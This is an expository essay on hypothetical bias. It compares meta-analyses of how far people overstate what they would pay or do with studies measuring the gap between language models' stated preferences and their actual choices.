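# Hypothetical bias in people as a yardstick for the gap between what language models say and what they choose

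## What hypothetical bias is and how the same gap is measured in language models

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the value people put on something when they imagine paying for it and the value they put on it when they have to pay. Economists worry about it because they often have to rely on surveys. A government deciding whether to remove a dam or bring wolves back to a national park, for example, wants to know what the change is worth to the public. These changes have no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay. The answers tend to be too high, though not always and not by a constant amount. Bohm published the first comparison of imagined and actual payments in 1972, and economists have made nearly a hundred more since, as Loomis (2014) reports in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*.

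More recently, researchers have found a similar-looking gap in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that endorses a principle in general terms will often choose against it in a particular case. Papers on this gap, including *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), regularly cite economists' findings on hypothetical bias in people. Whether those findings are a suitable yardstick for models depends on what each group of researchers measured. If the measures are comparable, a model that is off by a third would look ordinary beside people who overstate by a third.

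### The experiment with people

A stated preference is what a person or model says it prefers or would choose when the answer has no consequences. Researchers infer a revealed preference from a choice whose consequences the chooser bears. A shopper states a preference when she tells a pollster that she prefers free-range eggs, and reveals one when she pays extra for them at the till. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up, usually in money, to get the eggs. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe it as the price at which she is indifferent between having the product and keeping the money.

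"Say-do gap" covers any measured disagreement between what a person or model states and what it then chooses or does. Hypothetical bias is much narrower, because economists measure it by changing only whether the choice has real consequences.

Researchers ask people whether they would buy an ordinary good, such as the electric juicer that Cummings and colleagues asked members of a church group about in 1995. In the standard version, they divide people into two groups and ask both the same question about the same good. One group answers knowing that no money will change hands. In the other, people who say yes pay for the good and take it home. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups are alike on average, and any difference between their answers comes from the payment. Some researchers question the same people twice instead, but people who have just said they would pay may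 then pay to look consistent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the juicer costs $10 and each group has 100 people. In the group that only imagines paying, 54 say they would buy it. In the group that has to pay, 40 do. Dividing the hypothetical figure by the actual one gives 54/40 = 1.35, a ratio economists call the calibration factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, 2 means people overstate twofold, and anything below 1 means they understate. With groups this small, a difference of 14 buyers is only about two standard errors, so a single experiment like this would barely be enough to distinguish the bias from chance. This is one reason economists pool many experiments.

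The median factor across the 28 studies that Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* is also 1.35, but it is a ratio of dollar amounts, whereas the example compares numbers of people. They left out 13 studies that gave only the percentage of people who said yes. A ratio of numbers of people changes with the price, even if the people and the juicer stay the same. At $2 nearly everybody in both groups might take the juicer, and the ratio would be close to 1. At $40 perhaps six people would say yes and two would buy, for a ratio of 3.

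Murphy and colleagues also required the hypothetical and actual values to be obtained by the same method. As a warning, they cite a 1987 study by Brookshire and Coursey that used an open-ended question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the actual ones. Two of its factors were at least 17 times the average of the comparable observations, and nobody can tell how much of that came from using real money and how much from changing the method.

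Researchers treat the paying group's answers as the truth, so they need a reason to believe them. Economists look for incentive compatibility, which means that people do best by answering truthfully. A take-it-or-leave-it price is incentive compatible. If the juicer is priced at $10, someone who values it at $8 loses $2 by buying it, and someone who values it at $13 gives up $3 of benefit by refusing.

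To measure an amount rather than a yes or no, researchers often use a lottery devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The participant names the most she would pay, and the researchers draw a price at random. If the price is at or below her figure, she must buy at that price; if it is above, she cannot buy. Say the juicer is worth $10 to her. If she names $14 and the draw is $12, she pays $12 for something worth $10. If she names $7 and the draw is $8, she misses a bargain. Her figure affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she cannot do better than to name $10. An ordinary auction with rising bids does not reveal the most the winner would pay, as Schmidt and Bijmolt note, because she stops bidding when the last rival drops out.

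Members of the group that only imagines paying have no reason to lie, but they also lose nothing by answering carelessly, unless they believe that their answers may affect what happens and what they pay. Economists call this belief consequentiality.

Murphy and colleagues assume that cash payments are an unbiased measure of value, but Loomis gives reasons to doubt it. With a public good such as a cleaner river, people can hope that others will pay, so their donations may fall short of what the river is worth to them. If so, part of the apparent overstatement in the survey comes from donations that are too low. Hypothetical pledges, by contrast, overstate value because they cost nothing and may help to get the fund started. Loomis also cites a survey about deer and elk hunting licences in which hunters stated values about half as high as their behaviour implied, as one would expect if they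 feared a higher fee.

Economists measure hypothetical bias even less consistently in choice experiments, where people pick among several products that differ in features such as price, than in studies of a single price. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, found that researchers in this area do not agree on which quantity to compare. Some use market shares, some use total willingness to pay, and some use the rate at which people trade one feature for another. Researchers also disagree on whether the benchmark should be an experiment with money at stake or real-world purchases. Some of these experiments involve no price, so a ratio of dollar values would be meaningless. Most of the work on language models resembles these choice experiments more than the juicer example.

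### The experiments with models

Researchers have used three designs on models. The table sets them beside the payment experiment.

| Design | Stated side | Choice side | What follows from the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and payment | "Would you buy this at $10?" | Buying it at $10, or not | The buyer loses $10 and gets the good |
| Scenario choice | A general question about a principle | A pick between actions in a described situation | Nothing |
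| Stipulated cost | A ranking, or a direct question about what the model likes | A pick in which one option costs points, coins or described pain | The cost exists only in the game |
| Carried-out choice | A ranking of tasks, if the researchers collect one | A pick between tasks | The model has to do the task |

A scenario choice is a choice among actions in a described situation, where the chosen action is never carried out. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, each with several matching scenarios. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a matching scenario, the model controls an autonomous car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into one other person, or two in a variant. The researchers put ten paraphrases of each general question to the models. A model's stated leaning was the share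 of its answers that favoured a principle, and what they call its revealed preference was the share of its scenario choices that fitted the same principle. In the chat interfaces, they used a fresh session for each prompt because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it, much as people do when questioned twice.

Their simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the two shares, so a model that backs a principle in 90% of the general questions and follows it in 50% of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation across all the question sets was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

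By economists' definitions, both sides of this comparison are stated preferences. Wang and colleagues make this objection, noting that the scenario was hypothetical and that the model had no good reason to infer that it faced an actual choice. The two sides also do not always involve the same question. One general prompt asks whether people rank looks above financial success when choosing a partner. The matching scenario tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000, and has it choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. A model could answer yes to the general prompt and pick Veronica without contradicting itself, because the general prompt is about other people.

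Other researchers have varied the same design. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with two possible actions each, and in one version also allowed the answers "Equal" and "Depends". It excluded those neutral answers when ranking the models' preferences and reported separately how often they occurred. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models hypothetical decisions, such as diagnoses with no real patient, and inferred from the pattern of decisions how many times more heavily each model weighted a missed case than a false alarm. It also asked the models directly for that ratio, and they often gave a different one. Because both figures are in the same unit, they can be compared more directly than the results in most of these studies.

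A stipulated cost exists only because the prompt states it. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), models play a game in which the goal is to score as many points as possible, and some options carry a penalty described as pain or a reward described as pleasure. Some models chose the points when the described pain was mild and gave points up when it was intense. An economist would look for this kind of graded trade-off, but no one knows whether anything happened to a model when it took a penalty or gave up points. The paper leaves open whether the models' representations of pain and pleasure motivate them at all.

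*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) pairs a model's stated preferences with a choice of this sort. The researchers identified the model's favourite and least favourite content and then let it choose among four rooms that held different content. In one condition the favourite room cost ten times as many coins as the aversive one, and in another the aversive room paid ten times as much as the favourite. A chooser who cared only for coins should almost never take the favourite room under these conditions, so even a modest share of visits to it could count as evidence of a preference. The researchers concede that a model may have been choosing between actions that yield many coins and actions that yield few, though they think the differences between models make this less likely. The model does get the room it chooses, but the price exists only as a description.

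Wang and colleagues would not count all such games as revealed preference. In one by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, a model that earns the maximum number of points receives a penalty such as shutdown. Wang and colleagues class it as a study of stated preferences.

The token game in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) falls somewhere in between. The model chooses between a sure number of made-up tokens and a gamble. From many such choices the researchers estimate its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good as a given gamble. A model that is indifferent between 40 tokens for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 40, ten below the gamble's average. In a later phase the tokens stand for money, computing hardware or influence over how helpful the model is. The question stays the same and only the stake changes, as with the juicer,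 but the model learns of the stake from the prompt and can't check whether it is real.

Wang and colleagues' study of 20 models is the clearest case of a choice that the model must then carry out. Each model names its choice on the first line of its reply, then has to do it. In one experiment, the options are a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 5 items or 10, with pairs going up to 80 or 160. Some jobs are tedious, like sorting, and others are creative, like inventing metaphors. In another experiment, the model picks which of two questions to answer, most of them from Quora. Another offers pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a collection of work assignments from 44 occupations.

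The researchers call the design incentive-compatible, with the task itself as the stake instead of money. A model that names a task it does not want has to do it. This follows the logic of a binding price, but it assumes that doing 160 items is a greater burden on the model than doing 80. Nobody has to defend the equivalent assumption for people, since a buyer is $10 poorer after the purchase, but it is much harder to say what a model loses in a long session of alphabetising. On the GDPval tasks, the researchers also cut every reply off at 300 tokens (short chunks of text) to save money. The models did not know this when they chose, so the cut-off should not have affected their choices, but it left most of the chosen work undone.

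The study alone also doesn't measure a gap, because it doesn't separately record what the models say they prefer. To measure one, researchers would have to ask the same models to rank the same tasks with no work to follow, then compare that ranking with the one from the study. The usual summary is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two rankings agree.

There are three ways to read the comparison with people. The first is that models' gaps are about as large as people's, which would fit what Gu and colleagues expect, that systems that learn from human text will show human inconsistencies. The second is that the gap comes from the question format, so changing the permitted answers, as *Mind the Gap* does, will change the gap. The third is that the comparison fails because a model's costs are only stipulated, so most of these experiments have no equivalent of the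 group that paid.

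## How much people overstate what they would pay

Judging whether a language model's gap is large or small by human standards requires a figure for people, and economists' published figures seem to disagree. In 1993 a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration suggested dividing survey values by two. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet estimated that people overstate by a factor of about 3. Murphy and colleagues reported a median factor of 1.35 in 2005, and in 2019 *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, by Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, again gave a factor of two. A researcher could therefore make a model look more consistent by comparing it with List and Gallet's figure instead of Murphy and colleagues'.

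The last three figures each come from a meta-analysis, a study that statistically combines the results of many earlier experiments. Each meta-analysis starts with a list of calibration factors, and a single experiment can supply several if the researchers tested several products or groups of people. The figures differ mostly because the economists averaged these lists in different ways.

### Why "about three" and "1.35" can both be right

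Suppose people in five experiments overstate what they would pay by factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10 (the numbers are invented). The median is 1.35. The mean is 3.13, which is higher than four of the five factors, because the factor of 10 makes up almost two thirds of their sum.

Economists also use a third kind of average, the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the factors and converting back. If people state twice what they pay in one experiment and half what they pay in another, it seems natural to say that there is no bias on average. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, which matches that judgment, while the ordinary mean is 1.25. For the five invented factors, the geometric mean is 2.04. Depending on the average used, the same five experiments can therefore support a claim that people overstate by a third, twofold or threefold.

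The 83 factors that Murphy and colleagues collected resemble the invented ones. They range from 0.76 to 25.08, with a mean of 2.60. Half lie between 0.85 and 1.50, and 70% are below 2. The ten largest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. Murphy and colleagues note that their mean is consistent with List and Gallet's result, so the two groups disagree much more about how to summarize the data than about the data. Harrison and Rutström found a similar skew in an earlier survey of 39 observations, where the mean bias was about 300% and the median was 67%.

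Other ways of summarizing the 83 observations give different ratios. The average stated value was $26.55 and the average payment was $11.69, a ratio of 2.27. The medians were $7.18 and $3.67, a ratio of 1.96. Sinden's 1988 study, one of the few that found no bias, supplied 17 of the 83 observations. When Murphy and colleagues replaced clusters like this one with their averages, 45 observations remained, with a median ratio of 1.50 and a mean ratio of 3.26.

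Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the question. A government that adds up survey values for many projects should use the mean, because a few very large overstatements would distort the total. Someone who wants to know how a typical experiment turns out needs the median. So do people who compare language models with humans, since they want to know whether a model's gap is unusual.

### Which experiments the economists pooled

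The meta-analyses also cover different experiments. List and Gallet had 29 studies with 58 observations. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that gave both a hypothetical and an actual value, and kept the 28 that met their rules about payment, currency and method. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) were less strict in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, the published version of the 2019 working paper. They required average hypothetical and actual values and a clear description of the design, but they let the method differ between the two values and recorded whether it did. They had 462 observations from 87 studies, about half on private goods and half on public ones. Their mean is 2.11 and their median 1.41, so the "factor of two" in the working paper is a mean.

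Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed more than 500 published and unpublished articles and kept 131 studies. They were especially interested in newer question formats and ways to reduce the bias. A year earlier, Foster and Burrows, in *Hypothetical bias*, had pooled 78 studies. They added variables for whether people were likely to be familiar with the good and whether its value came mainly from something other than using it, as when people pay to protect a species they will never see.

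Little and Berrens (2004) pooled 53 studies, recorded only whether each experiment found a statistically significant bias, and used a regression to find which features made a significant result more likely. This avoids the problem of extreme ratios, but an experiment with 30 participants and a large gap may count as showing no bias, while one with 3,000 participants and a small gap counts as showing it. Haghani and colleagues credit Little and Berrens with the highest overall bias factor in the literature, about 3.1.

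The lowest estimate, about 1.2, comes from *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. Schmidt and Bijmolt included only private goods and services. They needed a mean and a standard deviation for each value, so they wrote to researchers who had not published the standard deviation. They ended up with 115 observations from 77 studies.

These economists all judge survey answers against what people actually paid, a comparison called a test of criterion validity. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) reviewed such tests in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*. The experiments they cite go well beyond shopping and include studies of mosquito nets in Nigeria and nitrates in drinking water.

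### Outliers, statistical models and missing studies

A few extreme results can change a study's conclusions as well as its average. In a 2003 working paper, Murphy and colleagues rechecked List and Gallet's data and found 16 observations that seemed to contain coding errors and two that they could not trace to the original papers. Correcting these changed the numbers but not the conclusions. They then removed two factors, 28.20 and 25.79, from a study by Brookshire and Coursey that had used different methods for its two sides. After that, one of List and Gallet's main findings, that bias is smaller when people pay than when they accept payment, was no longer statistically significant.

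Economists disagree about how to treat results like these. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two of their 117 observations, in which people overstated by factors of about eight and nine. Murphy and colleagues kept all of theirs in the main analysis and found similar results without the largest five. They could find no pattern that explained the largest factors and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers. Their caution seems reasonable. If people occasionally say they would pay nine times what they do pay, a trimmed figure leaves out some real behavior, and anyone who quotes only that figure should say so.

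Schmidt and Bijmolt's average overstatement of 21% may also be too low. They write that they used natural logarithms, and their average of 0.19 does convert to 21% on that scale. However, they list the two excluded observations as 0.9079 and 0.9582, which are the base-10 logarithms of 8.09 and 9.08, the ratios of the dollar amounts they give for those studies. The natural logarithms would be 2.09 and 2.21. If the error affects only these two numbers, the 21% is still correct. If the whole data set was in base 10, an average of 0.19 would mean an overstatement of about 55%, which would be closer to the other meta-analyses. Until someone checks the underlying data, the 21% is weak evidence that people are nearly consistent about consumer goods.

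The estimates also depend on the statistical model. An ordinary regression treats every observation as independent evidence, even if 17 of them come from one study. Atozou and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which gives each study its own baseline and estimates how observations vary around it. This model fitted the data better than the ordinary regressions and gave smaller estimates of how well techniques for correcting the bias work.

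Experiments still differ from one another after the model accounts for the type of good, the participants and the question format. On the logarithmic scale, the study baselines have a standard deviation of 0.50, and observations within a study vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.42. The combined standard deviation is about 0.65, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9. So when the model predicts a calibration factor of 1.5, about two thirds of experiments should give results between 0.8 and 2.9.

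Published results can give a distorted picture if others never reach print, a problem called publication bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt took 22 of their 117 observations from unpublished work. They also drew a funnel plot, which sets each result against its precision. A gap on one side of the average among the small, imprecise experiments would suggest missing studies, but their plot was symmetric.

However, a funnel plot can't detect bias in researchers' choice of experiments. Nine of the studies in Murphy and colleagues' data tested a technique for correcting hypothetical bias and also reported results without it. Their median uncorrected factor was 2.66, about twice the median for the whole data set. One explanation is that researchers who want to test a correction choose situations in which they expect a large hypothetical bias. If so, part of the record overstates the bias that an ordinary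 survey would have.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Murphy and colleagues were most confident that the bias grows with the stated value. This is plausible because a budget limits what people can pay but not what they say they would pay. Their simplest equation predicts that people overstate by a factor of 1.84 at a stated value of $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55. But they also write that the factor is essentially 1 at $10 and reaches 2 at $32.50. The two sets of figures can't come from the same equation if the bias rises with the stated value. The published coefficients give about 2.0 at $10 and 2.7 at $32.50.

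Part of the trend could also come from how the calibration factor is calculated. The stated value is the numerator, so an experiment in which people happened to name high figures will have both a high stated value and a high factor. Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided this problem by using what people actually paid as the measure of a product's value. That amount is the denominator, so chance would tend to push the result the other way. They still found a larger bias for more expensive products, which makes the effect more believable.

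The evidence on other features is much weaker. The table shows what the meta-analyses found about three of them.

| Meta-analysis | Studies (observations) | Private good instead of public | Students as participants | Same people answer both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 (58) | Less bias | Not tested | No clear effect |
| Little and Berrens | 53 (85) | No clear effect | Not tested | No clear effect |
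| Murphy and colleagues | 28 (83) | Less bias in some models | More bias | Less bias |
| Foster and Burrows | 78 (432) | More bias | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Penn and Hu | 131 (908) | Less bias | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 (462) | No clear effect | No clear effect | More bias |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 (115) | Private goods only | Less bias, in raw averages | More bias |

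The meta-analyses disagree about whether hypothetical bias is larger for public goods or private ones. Economists had good reason to expect more bias for public goods, because people buy kitchen appliances fairly often but have little practice putting a price on a wolf population. In Atozou and colleagues' data, however, the median overstatement factor is almost the same for both, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

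Some individual experiments do find a difference between public and private goods, and they suggest that a good's moral character may matter more than whether it is public. Haghani and colleagues describe one by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, who found a significant bias when people valued contributions to a wildlife campaign but none when they valued a voucher for themselves. The two economists think people enjoy seeing themselves as generous and can do so in a survey without paying. Taylor and colleagues likewise found a larger bias for planting trees in public spaces than for a private good. If moral character does matter more, a meta-analysis that codes goods only as public or private would blur the effect, because it would put a popular beach in the same category as a wildlife fund.

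List and Gallet found more bias when people were asked the least money they would take to give something up than when they were asked what they would pay. They expected this because people are more used to buying than to selling. But only eight of their observations were about accepting payment, and the finding depended on two extreme ones. Penn and Hu, with many more studies, found less bias for accepting payment. Murphy and colleagues and Atozou and colleagues left such questions out because there were too few experiments.

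The format of the question may matter more. In an open-ended question people name an amount, while in a choice question they say yes or no to a price or pick among options. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice questions in every version of their model. This may be partly because a choice shows people the alternatives, so they are less likely to forget what else they could do with the money. Penn and Hu also found less bias in choice experiments, and little advantage in using auctions over a simple referendum question.

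Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods. The bias was about 10 percentage points higher when researchers inferred people's values from their choices among products than when they asked directly. Thirty of the observations used this indirect method for the hypothetical value, but only nine used an indirect method for the actual one. In at least 21 cases, then, researchers changed the method when they introduced real money, which Murphy and colleagues had tried to rule out. This weakens the comparison, though Atozou and colleagues found no significant effect from such a change, so it may not explain the whole difference.

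Atozou and colleagues also report that incentive-compatible formats reduce the bias for public goods and increase it for private ones. The evidence for the increase is weak, because the total effect for private goods cannot be distinguished from zero in the working paper's test.

Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but they could not tell whether the students or the setting caused it, because nearly all the student experiments took place in groups, usually in classrooms or laboratories. Most later meta-analyses found no clear effect of using students. This matters a little for the comparison with models, because almost half of the observations in Atozou and colleagues' data come from students alone. If students were much worse than other adults at predicting their own spending, the human data would be a poor guide to people in general.

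Results on asking the same people twice are also inconsistent. Murphy and colleagues found that it reduces the bias, as one would expect if people try to look consistent. Atozou and colleagues and Schmidt and Bijmolt found that it increases the bias. Murphy and colleagues warned that there is no theory for choosing the variables in these regressions, and that the results change with the choice. The meta-analyses still disagreed on the direction of some effects fifteen years and several hundred observations later.

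### Where the bias disappears or reverses

In some settings people do about what they say. Johnston's *Is hypothetical bias universal?* (2006) compared survey answers with votes in a binding public referendum and found no detectable bias. Atozou and colleagues estimate that referendum questions produce overstatement factors about 30% lower than other question formats do, although the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

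In a referendum, unlike in an ordinary survey, everybody pays if the measure passes, usually through a tax, so voters can't hope that their neighbours will cover the cost. Economists call this a coercive payment vehicle. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) explain that economists consider a yes-or-no survey question incentive compatible when it has this kind of payment and the survey may have consequences. They add that the format yields little information per person, which can make estimates imprecise. A match between a survey and a vote therefore shows that people answered accurately about one measure at one tax, but the survey could still have been wrong at a tax twice as high.

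In other comparisons, survey values are too low. In 1996 Carson and colleagues compared survey values with values that economists infer from behaviour, such as how far people travel to visit a lake. Their result, 0.89, is usually quoted as the average ratio of survey value to behavioural value, which would mean that people stated about 11% less than their behaviour implied. Murphy and colleagues, however, cite it as a correlation.

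Carson and colleagues' comparison shows that whether people appear to overstate or understate what they would pay depends partly on the benchmark. Someone who compared survey answers only with travel would conclude that people understate it. This does not cancel the evidence from experiments with payment. A value inferred from travel depends on assumptions, such as what an hour of driving is worth to the driver, and Murphy and colleagues note that such estimates contain a lot of unexplained variation. If the estimate from travel is too high, an accurate survey will look too low.

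Experiments sometimes find no gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Dickie and colleagues sold pints of strawberries and found that hypothetical and actual values agreed, though Harrison and Rutström later argued that the hypothetical values were 58% higher on average. In 16 of Schmidt and Bijmolt's 115 observations, people said they would pay less than they actually paid.

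Haghani and colleagues found that choice experiments in health research often show negligible bias, while those in consumer research and transport usually show a significant one. In many choice experiments, people overstate how likely they are to buy anything at all, but trade one feature off against another much as they do when the choice is real. For example, a traveller may overstate how often she would take a new train but be accurate about how many minutes saved are worth a dollar. A gap in one of these measures is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the other.

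### Which figure to quote

*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) still gives three as the average factor by which people overstate what they would pay, in a footnote citing an earlier paper. That figure is defensible, if somewhat high, as the mean of a skewed set of ratios, but it is wrong as a description of what usually happens when researchers ask people a hypothetical question.

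The most useful figures are probably those of Atozou and colleagues, because they pool many studies and report both the median and the mean. Their overall median of 1.41 combines two kinds of experiment. In 171 of the 462 observations, the researchers had used some technique to reduce the bias, such as warning people about it beforehand, and the median was 1.08. In the other 291, the median was 1.58 and the mean was 2.52. The second group is the natural comparison for a language model that hasn't been warned that its answers tend to be too generous.

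A careful summary would therefore be that the median overstatement among people who get no such help is about 40% to 60%. The lower end allows for the smaller medians in Murphy and colleagues' data, and for the possibility that researchers prefer to study situations with a large bias. The summary should also give the spread. About one observation in ten in Atozou and colleagues' data has a factor of roughly 4 or more, and a fair number of experiments find no bias or a negative one. A model that stated 2.5 times what it then paid would be further off than people are in most experiments, but still well within the human range. A model with no gap would also be within that range.

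## How far people's generous intentions exceed their conduct

Most experiments on language models are about morals or tastes, and few involve a price. Gu and colleagues, for example, asked models about sacrificing one life to save five. Psychologists have compared what people say about moral and generous acts with what they do, and their results may be a better comparison for these experiments than economists' results on payment.

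Psychologists measure the gap between intentions and conduct in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some report a correlation, which shows whether the people who say they will act are the ones who do. Others report levels, meaning how many people said they would act and how many did. If everyone gives a charity half of what they pledged, the correlation between pledges and gifts is 1, even though people pledged twice what they gave.

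### How well attitudes and intentions predict acts

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies that compared people's attitudes (how favourably they regard something) with what they later did, and found an average correlation of 0.38. Two other syntheses found similar correlations: 0.42 across 240 studies in Wallace (1993), *The behavior in attitude-behavior consistency*, and 0.41 across 797 in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005).

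Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do, as one would expect, since someone can approve of giving blood without planning to do it. *Intention—Behavior Relations* (Sheeran, 2002) combined ten earlier meta-analyses. *Intention Behaviour Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that these covered 422 studies and describes the average correlation between intentions and behaviour as large. McDermott (2016) gives it as 0.53, which means that intentions account for 28% of the variance in behaviour.

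These correlations are hard to translate into predictions about a single act. Suppose that half the people in a town intend to give blood this year and that half the town does give. If the correlation between intending and giving is 0.53, about 76 of every 100 people who intended to give would do so, as would about 24 of every 100 who did not. A forecaster who knew each person's intention would therefore be right about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With Kraus's 0.38 for attitudes, the forecaster would be right 69% of the time. Forecasts this accurate are useful for planning a blood drive but not very reliable for predicting whether a particular person will give.

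A correlation also doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. People who already give blood regularly will both intend to give and do it. Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but exceeded only about 64% of it in behaviour.

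If intentions cause behaviour and the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.53 predicts that a change of 0.66 in intentions will change behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35, which is almost exactly the 0.36 that the experiments found. By this rough calculation, the drop from 0.66 to 0.36 does not show that intentions matter less than the correlation suggests, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the experiments and the correlational studies covered different behaviours and a treatment can change behaviour without changing intentions. McDermott also found that some techniques strengthened people's intentions without affecting what they did.

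Kraus found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour when the two were equally specific. For example, someone's view of charity in general is a poor guide to whether she will give to a particular hospital on Friday. Several of the model experiments pair a general question with a particular scenario, and the same mismatch would also produce a weak link in a study of people. Wallace found that attitudes are better at predicting whether people approach or avoid something than whether they help or harm others. The average correlation across all kinds of behaviour therefore probably overstates how well attitudes predict moral conduct.

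### Forecasts of one's own generosity

In 2000, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published the best-known experiments on how much people overstate what they will do, which Dunning later described in The Psychologist. In one, 90% of the eligible voters in a large psychology class said they would vote in an upcoming US presidential election. Other students, who had only a little information about each of them, such as how interested they were in the election, predicted that 67% would vote. In the end 61% did, so at least 29 of every 90 students who said they would vote, or about 32%, did not.

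The strangers were thus off by 6 percentage points and the students by 29. Dunning says that he and his colleagues have seen this pattern repeatedly. Before a charity drive for the American Cancer Society, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil, but they expected only 56% of their peers to. The two forecasts cannot both be right, because the students are one another's peers.

The voting result also shows how overstatement limits a correlation. If 90% of people say they will do something and 61% do it, the correlation between saying and doing cannot exceed 0.42, even if everyone who acted had said they would. A correlation of about 0.4 between a yes-or-no forecast and a yes-or-no act can therefore occur when people's forecasts are a good guide to who will act but greatly overstate how many will.

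In another of Epley and Dunning's experiments, reported by ScienceBlog (2001), students had to assign an onerous task and an easier one to themselves and another person. The other person was either a college student or a 10-year-old girl who would presumably struggle with the harder task. Many students predicted that they would take the hard task, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who actually had to choose took the easy one, and they did so just as often when the other person was the girl. The forecasters overestimated both their generosity and how much their choice would depend on who the other person was.

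How much people overrate their own behavior varies by culture. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, ran three studies involving sharing a reward, giving money and avoiding rudeness. People from individualist cultures overestimated how well they would behave, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. The American students used as a yardstick for models therefore probably have an unusually large gap between what they say they would do and what they do.

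People can also behave better than they expect. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave one group a chance to cheat on a maths test and asked another to predict what they would do. The first group cheated less than the second expected to. The researchers emphasise the role of emotion, which people feel less strongly when they only imagine cheating. If this explanation is right, it also fits Epley and Dunning's results. Forecasters leave out the feelings that a real situation produces, so they are too pessimistic about themselves when the missing feeling is guilt and too optimistic when it is reluctance to do a boring task.

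### Money against another person's pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the few experiments that compare an imagined moral choice with a real one. Each of 20 participants received a £20 note and watched a video feed of another person's hand in a nearby laboratory. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to that person. Spending the full £1 prevented the shock, and spending nothing led to the strongest one. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. The other person was an actor and the videos were recorded in advance. But the participants had met the actor and felt a mild sample shock, and the researchers excluded four other people who had significant doubts about the setup.

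A second group of 26 people read a short description of the same situation and said they would keep £1.53 of the £20 on average. The people who faced the real decision kept an average of £12.52, and every one of them kept something. In a separate survey, 74% of 88 people had predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

The researchers correctly say that people kept more than seven times as much when the choice was real. The gap can also be measured by what people gave up, which was £18.47 when the choice was imagined and £7.48 when it was real. This gives a calibration factor of about 2.5, which is large but not extraordinary, and roughly equal to the mean overstatement in payment experiments that do nothing to correct for hypothetical bias. A researcher who compared a model with these participants could accurately call the human gap sevenfold or two-and-a-half-fold,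 depending on which measure they used.

The two groups also answered different kinds of question. In the written version, people said whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep the money. The average of £1.53 kept and the standard deviation of 5.43 are what would result if 24 of the 26 people gave up everything and two kept everything. In the real version people could compromise, for example by paying 40p a round and accepting a milder shock. Murphy and colleagues' rule against changing the method along with the stakes would make this comparison doubtful.

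FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested what it takes to close the gap without real money or real shocks, using three more imaginary versions. One was a longer written description. In another, people worked through the 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, which the researchers call the near-real version, people also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. Each addition raised the amount people said they would keep, and the average in the near-real version was about the same as in the real one.

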